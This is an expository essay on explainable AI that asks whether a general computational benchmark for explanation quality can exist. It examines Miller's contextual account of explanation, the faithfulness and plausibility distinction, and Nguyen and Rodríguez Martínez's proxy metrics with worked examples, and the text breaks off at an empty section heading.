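# Can there be a general computational benchmark for explanation quality?

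## What it means for explanation quality to depend on explainer and explainee

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning concerned with making the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Most models now in use are opaque. For example, a neural network can return a diagnosis or a credit decision without even its developers knowing how it did so. In response, researchers have developed many explanation methods, which are programs that take a model and one of its outputs and produce an account of how the model arrived at that output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that a human can understand.

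*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output, so somebody has to choose between them, which is hard. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem they had faced (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). In other areas of machine learning, researchers usually settle such choices with a benchmark, a fixed test that scores every competitor. A general computational benchmark for explanations would be one automatic procedure that ranks explanations of every type, for every receiver and every purpose.

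Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) argued that a general computational benchmark for explanation quality is unlikely because explanations are contextual. They take this term from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It means that whether an explanation is good depends on who gives it (the explainer), who receives it (the explainee) and what question the explainee has in mind.

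### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output: debts −0.5, income −0.2, years in current job +0.1. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input that would have led to a different output, such as the same application with debts of €4,000 instead of €9,000, which the model approves. A free-text explanation is a sentence or two of ordinary language, such as "The applicant's debts are high for someone on this income."

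It is not obvious how to score these kinds of explanation on one scale. A program can test a feature attribution by deleting the feature with the largest number and checking whether the output changes, but an explanation written as a sentence has no such numbers to show which feature to delete. Nauta and colleagues leave counterfactuals out of their list of explanation types because a counterfactual can be text, an image or a table, and differs from other explanations in the type of question it answers.

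### Faithfulness and plausibility

"Good" can also mean two different things, even before considering who receives the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. An add-on component trained on human-written explanations will produce fluent text that people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that the text has any connection to the model's decision. Conversely, a model trained on flawed data may rely on a nonsensical pattern. A faithful explanation will then show that pattern, and a reader may well conclude that the explanation method is broken.

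Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights words in a text to show what mattered to the model. In fact, it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust outputs that come with highlighted punctuation. Every explanation would still be false, so an improvement in users' performance is not evidence of faithfulness. On this view, human judgements of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

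Faithfulness looks like the best candidate for a quality that a program could score without reference to who gives or receives the explanation, because it is a relation between an explanation and a model. But Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They ask for a graded measure that would show when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. To apply that standard, someone has to specify what the method will be used for.

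Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, so it depends on who receives the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) also ties it to the explainer, treating plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. People explain things to learn, check someone else's understanding, teach, assign blame or persuade, and being convincing serves some of these ends better than others. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) does report a positive correlation between the plausibility and faithfulness of language models' free-text explanations, though the sample was small and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility.

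### Miller's argument

An explanation can be faithful and plausible but still useless to the person who asked for it. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought most XAI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He concentrates on what he calls everyday explanations, which explain why a particular thing happened. His conclusions therefore apply more directly to a user asking about one decision than to a scientist studying how a model works in general.

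His first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than some Q that they had expected, which Miller calls the foil. An earlier paper, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's *Explainable AI* (2017), gives the example of a Mr Jones who opens a window. "Because he was hot" is a fine answer if the questioner expected the window to stay shut. It fails if the questioner wondered why he did not turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason for doing either. It also fails if the questioner wondered why he, rather than Ms Smith, whose seat was nearer, opened the window. The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for explaining why P rather than Q is to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

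According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber deny that all why-questions have a foil. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that the right answer is then an unbroken causal chain. I do not think this objection supports the view that explanation quality is independent of context.

If this account is right, the same words, "Why P?", can call for a long causal story or a single difference, depending on whether the person asking is curious or surprised.

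The second finding is that people rarely want the complete cause of an event and instead select a few causes. One short story about a fatal car crash, used in psychology experiments, contains over 20 events and 30 causes, but people explain the crash with one or two of them. Which ones they pick depends on whose perspective they take. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants to complete an "if only" sentence that would undo the crash. Those who imagined themselves in the victim's family tended to change something unusual he had done that day. Those who imagined themselves in the truck driver's family more often changed something the driver had done.

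Third, causes make better explanations than probabilities. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. The most probable cause is not necessarily the best explanation either. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, oxygen was certainly present, while the faulty seal was only a likely cause. People still prefer the seal as an explanation because they already know about the oxygen.

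The last finding is that explanations are social. They transfer knowledge from one party to another, and explainers shape them according to what they think the explainee believes. Miller takes all four findings to show that explanations are contextual. An event has many causes, the explainee cares about a few of them, the explainer picks from those few, and the two may then argue about the explanation.

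### What the explainer adds

The psychologist Denis Hilton, on whom Miller draws heavily, argues that explanation is social because "to explain" is a three-place predicate: "Someone explains something to someone." A person can perceive or infer a cause alone, but explaining it takes a hearer. Hilton therefore describes two stages, in which the explainer first diagnoses why the event happened and then presents the diagnosis in a way that closes a gap in the hearer's knowledge. Miller thinks much of existing XAI stops after the diagnosis.

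An experiment by Slugoski and colleagues shows that, at the presentation stage, an explanation depends on the explainer's beliefs about the listener. Participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and then had to explain the assault to another person. Some believed that this person already knew about George's character, while others believed that the person knew about the circumstances of the fight. The event and the evidence were the same for all participants, but they adjusted their explanations to supply what they thought the listener was missing.

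The same words can affect people differently depending on who says them. Dodd and Bradshaw gave people an account of a car accident that came either from a neutral bystander or from one of the drivers. People trusted the bystander more. They later recalled false assumptions in the account as facts when it came from the bystander, but not when it came from the driver.

Explainers also have their own aims. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better if the aim is to win a user's trust. Jacovi and Goldberg regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. This is understandable, because the company that deploys a model may want its customers to accept a decision, while the customers want to know whether they should. The same explanation could score well for the company's purpose and badly for the customers'.

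### The arthropod classifier

Miller illustrates his survey with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) by a handful of features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

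A user asks why the program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. "It has eight legs" is a good answer, since beetles have six. The user then asks why the program did not call it an octopus. The same answer no longer helps, because an octopus has eight arms, which the user counts as legs. The right reply is that the program only classifies arthropods. The model, the picture and the eight-legs answer are the same in both cases, so the difference in the answer's quality comes from the question.

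Which explanation is better depends on the foil even when the foil, unlike the octopus, is one of the program's possible outputs. Suppose the program labels a picture as a fly, and consider two true explanations from the table: "it has five eyes" and "it has no stinger". If the user expected a beetle, only the first answers the question, since beetles have no stinger either. If the user expected a bee, only the second does, since bees also have five eyes.

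Now suppose that a program scores explanations with a context-free metric, a function of the form

Q(explanation, model, input)

that makes no reference to a user or a purpose. It has to give "five eyes" one number and "no stinger" one number. If the first number is higher, the ranking is wrong for the user who expected a bee. If the second is higher, it is wrong for the user who expected a beetle, and a tie is wrong for both. No cleverness in the design of Q can get round this, because the information that decides the matter is not among its inputs.

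The remedy is to add that information. An indexed metric has the form

Q(explanation, model, input; receiver, task)

and its scores are valid only for the receiver and task that appear after the semicolon. In the fly example the task would include the foil, and a very crude metric would do: give an explanation 1 if the feature it cites differs between the fact and the foil, and 0 if not. "Five eyes" then scores 1 against the beetle and 0 against the bee, which is correct, and no person has had to judge anything. "Contextual" does not mean "impossible to compute".

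Miller describes a formal model by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that represents the explainee by the set of situations he or she considers possible. An explanation rules out some of these situations until the cause is clear. If the model also includes probabilities, one explanation has more explanatory power than another when learning it raises the probability of the event by more. The same formula can therefore rank explanations differently for two people who start from different beliefs.

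But somebody has to supply the extra inputs. People often don't state their foil, and Miller warns that eliciting it may be difficult or even infeasible. Reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" does not help, because a proper answer would have to list all the causes of P. He suggests using the normal case as the foil instead. For instance, a program that assesses the risk of glaucoma could compare the patient with a typical person who does not have the disease. This is still a guess about which foil the explainee has in mind, though often a sensible one.

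### What holds across people

Miller's survey gives some reason to think that explanation quality does not vary without limit from one person to the next. In his section on how people evaluate explanations, Miller reports that experiments repeatedly find a preference for explanations that cohere with what people already believe, are simple (cite few causes), and are general (account for many events). If quality did vary without limit, even an indexed metric would be hopeless, because every new user would need a new one.

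Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and was suffering from fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had both mononucleosis and a stomach virus. They may simply have been judging probability, since three separate causes are less likely than one if all are equally common. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment in which she told people how common each disease was and made the combination of causes more likely than the single cause. The preference for the single cause weakened but did not disappear.

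A program can count the causes an explanation cites and the events it covers, so simplicity and generality suit a context-free metric. Coherence suits one less well, because it depends on whose beliefs the explanation has to fit. People also prefer simple, general and coherent explanations only when other things are equal, which they often are not. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a song recommender explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Users liked the correct but incomplete ones least, which is a reason for caution about rewarding brevity. Vasilyeva and colleagues found that people's ratings of different types of explanation shifted with the task they had been given. For explanations of AI models in particular, Dembinsky and colleagues cite studies in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and the rater's cultural background.

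Miller is unimpressed by programs that select explanations for simplicity, minimality or probability alone, because they ignore whether an explanation is relevant to the question or to the explainee. One can reasonably conclude from the evidence that such measures can help to choose among explanations that already answer the question, but cannot identify which explanations answer it.

### Three things a general benchmark could be

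Whether a general benchmark is possible depends a good deal on what "general" means, and people use the word for at least three things.

A general benchmark can mean a single metric that ranks all explanations regardless of context or audience, much as accuracy ranks classifiers. The fly example rules out such a metric, at least if quality includes answering the question that was asked. A metric restricted to faithfulness could still rank all explanations this way, but it would not measure explanation quality as a whole.

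It can also mean a set of separate scores. Nauta and colleagues break quality down into twelve properties, including correctness (their name for faithfulness), completeness, compactness and coherence (their name for plausibility), and recommend that researchers measure as many as they can. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Researchers can score any explanation this way, whoever is going to read it. But if one explanation is more complete and another more compact, somebody has to decide how much each property counts before ranking them, and a doctor at a bedside will decide differently from an auditor with a week to spend. Agreed minimum scores would at least rule out bad explanations. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) looked for such minimums in fifteen earlier surveys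 and found none.

Finally, it can mean one procedure that takes the receiver as an input. The benchmark is then an indexed metric, which uses the same procedure for everybody but produces rankings that hold only for the given receiver and task. Miller's argument does not rule this out, and Halpern and Pearl's model is a sketch of what it might look like. It is still an open question whether anyone can describe a real receiver to a program well enough for the scores to match what happens when that person reads the explanation.

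### Testing explanations on people

That last question is empirical. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) supplies the standard vocabulary for it and distinguishes three levels of evaluation, from most to least expensive.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing real tasks. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the evaluation measures whether they diagnose better with its explanations. Explanations written by other humans are a natural baseline. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence available, but only about the application tested.

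Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Researchers may show participants two explanations and ask which is better. They may show an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output, which tests simulatability, or how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model. Or they may ask how the input would have to change for the output to be different. These tasks are not interchangeable, because choosing the better explanation measures something close to plausibility, whereas correctly predicting the output shows some grasp of what the model does.

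Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces measurements on people with an automatic proxy score, such as the number of features in an explanation. Any general computational benchmark would be an evaluation of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments on people have validated them, but also accept them for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

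They also propose a way to find out which proxies suit which uses. It starts with a large table that has a row for each real-world task, a column for each explanation method, and in each cell a measure of how well people did on that task with that method. Statistical techniques could then look for a small number of hidden factors behind the results. The factors they suggest include how much time the user has, how expert the user is, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model. If every row ranked the methods in the same order, one score would be enough for all tasks. If the rows fell into a few clusters, a few scores would be enough, each labelled with the tasks it covers. If no two rows agreed, no benchmark could generalise from one task to another.

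Nobody has filled in that table, and researchers have been slow to collect the entries. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, and 58% reported some quantitative evaluation. Only 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved experts in the relevant field, which comes to about 16 papers. The share with user studies stayed at around 20% over the period, while quantitative evaluation became slightly more common.

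Newer counts are lower. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability in a large database and could confirm a test on people in only 128 (0.7%). That figure is surely too low, because they looked for user studies only in papers whose titles or abstracts contained certain phrases, such as "user interview". But they point out that even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. Some of the 128 studies were also weak. In some, participants only answered yes or no when asked whether they thought something was explainable, and 13 papers did not report how many people took part.

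The most recent count, by Moshkovitz and colleagues, covers 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 11% included user studies, while 56% claimed to have evaluated faithfulness. A language model classified the papers, and agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers that they checked by hand. This review and the earlier one by Nauta and colleagues cover different conferences and select papers differently, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that the share of user studies has halved. Neither includes conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. On any of these counts, though, most new explanation methods are published without the test on people that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted before anyone relied on a proxy.

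## Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020): the claim and their partial metrics

The argument against a general benchmark comes from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020). In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, they define several automatic proxy scores for explanations, but warn at the start: "A general computational benchmark across all possible methods is unlikely to be possible."

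They defend this in three sentences, on the grounds that interpretability is inherently subjective and that explanations are, as Miller found, contextual. With the missing step filled in, the argument runs:

1. Explanations are contextual.
2. So the perceived quality of an explanation depends on the explainer, the explainee and what the explainee wants to know.
3. A general computational benchmark would score explanations without reference to any of these.
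4. So a general computational benchmark is unlikely to be possible.

Only line 1 comes from Miller, who does not mention benchmarks in the passage Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez cite, which is about what explanations are. Line 2 is their interpretation, and it is fair given Miller's evidence. The conclusion also depends on line 3, which they never state.

Line 3 is true by definition of a context-free metric, so the argument does rule out a single score that ranks all explanations for all audiences. The fly example showed that "unlikely" is too cautious for that kind of benchmark. But line 3 is false of an indexed metric, which takes the receiver and the task as inputs. The argument also doesn't count against a set of separate scores, unless someone combines them into one ranking. And since line 2 concerns *perceived* quality, the argument doesn't apply to faithfulness. Nguyen and Rodríguez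 Martínez can therefore propose automatic scores in the same paper without contradicting themselves.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) starts from the same premise but takes a different approach. It defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and some purpose, and calls these three things the explanation's context. It proposes that a model is explainable if there is an explanation that represents it accurately, is in a language the audience understands, and fulfils the purpose. This test classifies models as explainable or not and does not rank explanations, but it builds context into the criterion instead of giving up on having one.

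### Pixels, regions and examples

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's second reason is that explanation methods produce different forms of explanation. For a model that classifies photographs, traditional feature attribution gives every pixel a number, LIME gives numbers to whole regions of the image, and MMD-Critic shows example images without numbers. They believe that no single implementation of a metric could apply to all three.

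This point is separate from the claim that explanations are contextual, although Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez present it as another consequence of that claim. Even if everybody had the same knowledge and asked the same question, a formula that works by deleting important pixels would have nothing to delete in a set of example images. Conversely, a context-free metric cannot rank "it has five eyes" against "it has no stinger", even though the two explanations have the same form.

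Recent work supports the second reason, even within feature attribution. *NObSP* (2026), which proposes a way to break a neural network's output into contributions, finds pixel-by-pixel deletion unsuited to explanations that highlight regions, and deletes regions instead. It adds that no single metric is neutral across families of attribution methods. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, recalculates its complexity scores over groups of features. So researchers can adapt a metric to a new form, but they have to choose the regions or groups each time.

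This reason is narrower than the first because it applies only to formulas that operate on the parts of an explanation. A test in which people see an explanation and predict the model's next output works equally well for numbers, examples and sentences.

### What they think a program can measure

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez keep three qualities that they think a program can measure: simplicity, broadness (how generally the explanation applies) and fidelity. They take fidelity from machine learning and draw on psychology and philosophy for the other two.

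For the psychology, they rely on Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), which reviews experiments on people's preference for simple and broad explanations. Lombrozo thinks both qualities are hard to define, and one study she describes poses a problem for measuring simplicity by counting. Suppose a patient has lost weight and is tired. One explanation is poor appetite and insomnia, which are two unexplained causes. Another is that depression caused the poor appetite and insomnia, which makes three causes, but only the depression is unexplained. In fictional cases with this structure, people favoured the explanation with fewer unexplained causes, even when it had more causes in total, and there was no sign that they cared about the total. A program that counts the features in an explanation may therefore not be measuring the simplicity that people prefer.

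Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez draw their philosophy from Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski, who distinguish five dimensions of explanatory power: non-sensitivity, precision, factual accuracy, degree of integration and cognitive salience. They use all of these except precision, but change some of the meanings. Knowles and Saatsi (2019) report the original definitions in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*. By those definitions, an explanation is non-sensitive if it continues to hold when the explaining factors take other values. For example, Newton's explanation of the tides would still work if the moon had a different mass. Degree of integration is how well an explanation connects with other theories. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez instead treat non-sensitivity as robustness to unimportant details and integration as general applicability.

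Cognitive salience, the ease with which someone can follow an explanation, keeps its meaning but causes a different problem. The 2020 paper says people could assess explanations objectively on these dimensions. But in *Explanatory Power*, Saatsi (2022) reads the philosophers as saying that pragmatic and contextual factors always play a part, and that how easily someone can extract information from an explanation depends on their training and skills. A count of features doesn't reflect those differences, because it gives the same number for a statistician and a loan applicant.

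### Scoring the features

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez split every explanation method into a feature extractor, which determines what the explanation is about, and the explanation method proper, which gives information about those features. They compare the extractor to an alphabet and the method to a grammar. For the bank's model, the extractor might turn "debts of €9,000" into "high debts", and the method would then assign that feature a number. They score the two parts separately because changing either one can make an explanation better or worse.

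To score the extractor they use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

Here X is the original input, Z is what the extractor produces from it, Y is the model's output, and H is uncertainty, usually in bits. A low I(X, Z) means that the extractor has discarded much of the detail, so the explanation is simpler and covers more cases. A high I(Z, Y) means that you can still predict the model's output from what remains, which they count as fidelity.

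Suppose that debts come in eight equally common levels and the bank's model refuses the top four. The exact level carries 3 bits. An extractor that labels the top four levels "high" and the rest "low" keeps only 1 of those bits, but I(Z, Y) is still 1 bit, its maximum, because the label determines the outcome. If the extractor labels only the top two levels "high", I(Z, Y) falls to 0.31 bits.

They tried the score on a small decision tree that uses ten measurements of a page from a twelfth-century Bible to identify which of 12 copyists wrote it. The tree's rules are known, so they could check LIME's explanation against them. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input and reports how good the fit is as a score called R², where 1 is perfect. They ran LIME on one page with the original measurements, with three randomly chosen measurements overwritten by an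 absurd value, and with exact numbers replaced by ranges.

| Features | I(X, Z) | I(Z, Y) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Three overwritten at random | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Ranges | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

With the original measurements, LIME ranked all the features the tree uses above the rest and correctly showed which of them counted for the tree's answer and which against. With the damaged measurements, it made mistakes, especially about which features counted for or against the answer, because the damage affected the distance between columns, which the tree needs. Yet R² was three times as high as with the original measurements. The ranges gave a better explanation than the damaged measurements but had the lowest R², so anyone choosing by R² would have picked the worst explanation.

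The researchers conclude that fit scores can mislead, but their own fidelity score also ranks the damaged features first, at 0.51. This must be an estimation error, since damaging data cannot add information about the output. Even allowing for that error, the damaged features score well above the ranges, which explained the decision better. The researchers concede that mutual information may not track how inaccurate an explanation is. One problem is that it averages over the whole dataset, while the explanation concerns one page, for which the damage happened to matter.

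### Scoring feature attributions

For feature attributions they begin with a definition of importance. A feature is important to the extent that the prediction would be imprecise if you did not know its value. To calculate this for feature i, keep all the other features as they are, let feature i vary, and average the resulting error:

eᵢ = E[ l(y*, f(x with xᵢ varying)) ]

where f is the model, y* is its actual output and l is a measure of error. Three metrics follow.

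Monotonicity is the Spearman correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the eᵢ. It is 1 if both put the features in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) still uses a version of it from the Quantus software toolkit.

Non-sensitivity counts mistakes about irrelevant features. If A₀ is the set of features with an attribution of zero and X₀ is the set of features that the model ignores, non-sensitivity is |A₀ △ X₀|, the number of features in exactly one of the sets. A score of zero is best. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski use the term differently.

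Effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features that you have to know in order to predict the output well enough:

k* = the smallest k for which E[ l(y*, f(x with all but the top k features varying)) ] < ε

An explanation with a low value is both simple and broad, because the remaining features can change without affecting the prediction much. The evaluator chooses the tolerance ε. *VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces a new attribution method, sets it at 0.05.

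The first test uses a formula in place of a model, so that the right answer is known:

f(x) = ⅔·e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃·sin(x₂) + x₂

The example has six variables between 0 and 1, but x₄ and x₅ don't affect the output. The input to explain is (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86). Saliency scores each variable by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with that variable. A second method multiplies the gradient by the variable's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, here all zeros, to the input, then multiplies it by the variable's change from the baseline. If l is squared error and an unknown variable is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the attributions have the sizes below, which give exactly the monotonicity scores in the paper.

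| Variable | Error if unknown (eᵢ) | Saliency | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0.513 | 1.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| x₁ | 0.181 | 1.37 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| x₂ | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| x₃ | 0.091 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| x₄, x₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Saliency ranks the variables correctly except that it ties x₀, the most important variable, with x₁, and it scores 0.99. Input × gradient ranks x₃ above x₀ and scores 0.82. Integrated gradients ranks x₀ below x₁, x₂ and x₃ and scores 0.59.

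Effective complexity also penalizes this mistake. Saliency's top three variables are x₀, x₁ and x₃. Knowing these is enough, because x₃ is so close to 1 that −x₃·sin(x₂) nearly cancels x₂, so saliency scores 3. Integrated gradients leaves x₀ out of its top three, so it needs all four variables and scores 4. These scores depend on the tolerance ε. If ε were 0.001, the small error from leaving out x₂ would matter too, and every method would score 4.

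Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez are too quick to regard the ordering that integrated gradients gives as incorrect. Its signed attributions add up to 0.74, which is exactly how much the output rises between the all-zero baseline and the input. The method therefore correctly explains what took the output from 0.67 to 1.40, with the baseline serving as a foil. It does badly at identifying which variable one would most need to know, which is what monotonicity tests. Even a metric with no user in its formula evaluates explanations as answers to a particular question.

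The second test uses a neural network that sorts news by topic, and a single 25-word excerpt about mercenaries accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea.

| Method | Function: monotonicity | Function: effective complexity | News: monotonicity | News: effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.99 | 3 | 0.00 | 17 |
| Input × gradient | 0.82 | 3 | 0.35 | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 4 | 0.20 | 6 |

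The order of the methods changes completely. Saliency goes from first to last on both metrics, and integrated gradients now has by far the lowest effective complexity. The two metrics also rank the methods differently on the news text, where input × gradient has the best monotonicity. The researchers interpret this to mean that integrated gradients found the most important *group* of words without estimating each word's importance accurately.

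To check this, they kept each method's most important words and replaced the others with random ones. The network gave the same topic about as often with the six words from integrated gradients (76% of the time) as with the 17 from saliency (77%). This confirms that the six words are enough for the network. But the check nearly repeats the effective complexity calculation, so it does not show that a reader would find six words a better explanation. With only one point of one function and one news item, we also cannot tell how much of the reversal is due to the task and how much to the particular input. The reversal does show that a ranking from one test may not carry over to another.

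### A filter before the user study

User studies are slow and expensive, so the researchers intend the metrics to narrow many candidate explanations down to a few, which are then tested with participants. They do not want anyone to choose the best explanation from these scores alone. They say the most appropriate method depends on the task and the target user, because these determine how to trade simplicity, broadness and fidelity against one another.

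Their test of example-based explanations shows such a trade-off. They took a network that recognises rotated handwritten digits and had three methods choose six typical images of each digit. For these they needed different metrics, non-representativeness and diversity. Non-representativeness is the average error between the prediction being explained and the network's output on the examples, and diversity is based on the distances between the examples.

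| Metric | K-medoids | MMD | ProtoDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-representativeness (lower is more faithful) | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Diversity (higher is more varied) | 8.81 | 9.59 | 11.01 |

K-medoids is the most faithful method, but its examples are the least varied. Someone who saw only its examples of the digit 4 might conclude that a 4 needs an open top and thin strokes, but the other methods' examples show that the network also accepts 4s with closed tops. ProtoDash includes images that the network may be confusing with other digits, which would help a developer looking for errors but probably confuse anyone else. The paper gives no formula for deciding which of these considerations matters more.

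A cautious filter would discard a method only if another did at least as well on every score. In the test on the formula, that would leave only saliency. On the news text, it would discard saliency and leave the other two for users to compare. This is a sensible way to save money if people's preferences broadly follow the scores. If they don't, the filter may discard the explanation people would find most useful before anyone sees it. The paper's experiments had no participants, so they don't show whether preferences follow the scores.

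### How a survey took up the claim

Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021) repeat the claim almost word for word in their survey of evaluation methods, *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, and cite the 2020 paper. They make one change, perhaps by accident, replacing the explainer with "the explanation itself" in the list of what quality depends on.

The survey also repeats the second reason, but more firmly. The earlier paper said "we believe" that no implementation of metrics could cover all methods. Zhou and colleagues call such an implementation impossible in both their abstract and conclusion, without giving a new argument. A reader of the survey could easily mistake the claim for a finding.

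They do give a good example of the first reason. A customer whose bank has declined a mortgage may want only the main reasons, while a court may require a full list of factors. A score such as effective complexity, which favors explanations that use few features, would suit the customer but mislead the court.

Their table of metrics gives some indirect support to the second reason. It has 17 rows, sorted by type of explanation, and no metric appears under more than one type. Six rows include metrics from the 2020 paper, among them the only two for example-based explanations. Most metrics for attributions measure how accurate an explanation is, while those for the other types mostly measure how simple it is. The gaps may reflect which metrics researchers have chosen to build more than which ones are possible.

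Zhou and colleagues agree that automatic scores should only guide the choice of explanations for a user study, since a good score may not be direct evidence that an explanation works. They want researchers to combine both kinds of evaluation and report how much each metric contributes to the overall assessment. They found very little work that compared explanations this way.

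## Feature attributions: automatic faithfulness scores and a test with people

A context-free metric should be most likely to work for the faithfulness of feature attributions, which at least all have the same form. Most of the available software also deals with attributions. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) reports 86 metrics in 17 toolkits. Of these, 51 apply to feature importance and 52 to heatmaps, which are attributions drawn over an image. Two apply to example-based explanations and two to decision rules.

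### Deleting the important features

The best-known score is deletion. If an attribution ranks the features correctly, removing the top ones should change the output quickly. A program removes the top feature, runs the model again and records the output, then removes the second feature as well, and so on. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define the score as the average output over L such steps:

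Deletion = (1/L) × [ f(x without top 1) + f(x without top 2) + … + f(x without top L) ]

A low score is good. Some researchers report the fall in the output instead, so that a high score is good.

The trouble is that most models need a value for every feature, so the program cannot really remove anything. It has to put in some other value. Suppose the bank's model works with debts and income in thousands of euros:

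refusal score = 50 + 5 × debts − income − 2 × years in job

It refuses anyone who scores above 50. An applicant with debts of 9, an income of 25 and two years in the job scores 66. Attribution A ranks debts first and income second, and attribution B reverses that order. The program could replace a feature with zero, or with the value for the bank's average customer, who has debts of 7 and an income of 45.

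| Replacement | Attribution | Top feature replaced | Top two replaced | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A (debts first) | 21 | 46 | 33.5 |
| Zero | B (income first) | 91 | 46 | 68.5 |
| Average customer | A (debts first) | 56 | 36 | 46 |
| Average customer | B (income first) | 46 | 36 | 41 |

A wins easily when the replacement values are zeros, but B wins when they are averages. The model treats an income of zero as earning nothing, not as missing information, so refusal becomes more likely. Neither replacement is a mistake. Using zeros compares the applicant with somebody who has no debts and no income, while using averages compares the applicant with the average customer. Like the baseline of integrated gradients, the replacement value is a foil that somebody has to choose.

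The choice of a neutral value is even less clear for photographs. Gevaert and colleagues tried three options. Replacing a pixel with the dataset's average colour hardly changes it if it was already close to that colour. Random colours produce speckled images unlike any in the training data, so the model's output may be arbitrary. Blurring can leave the information in place.

They nevertheless found that the choice made only a moderate difference on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Deletion scores with average and blurred pixels had a correlation of 0.87, and those with blurred and random pixels 0.75. They conclude that different versions of a metric are largely redundant, but these correlations don't show that the versions rank explanation methods the same way. They were calculated separately for each method and then averaged, so they show only that the same images tend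 to get high scores. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) looks at the ranking of methods itself and finds it highly sensitive to the replacement value.

ROAR tries to avoid the problem by retraining the model after each removal, so that it adapts to images with missing pixels. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained model may start to use other parts of the image. The score would then reflect which pixels are informative in general, rather than which ones the original model used.

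### Whether the scores agree

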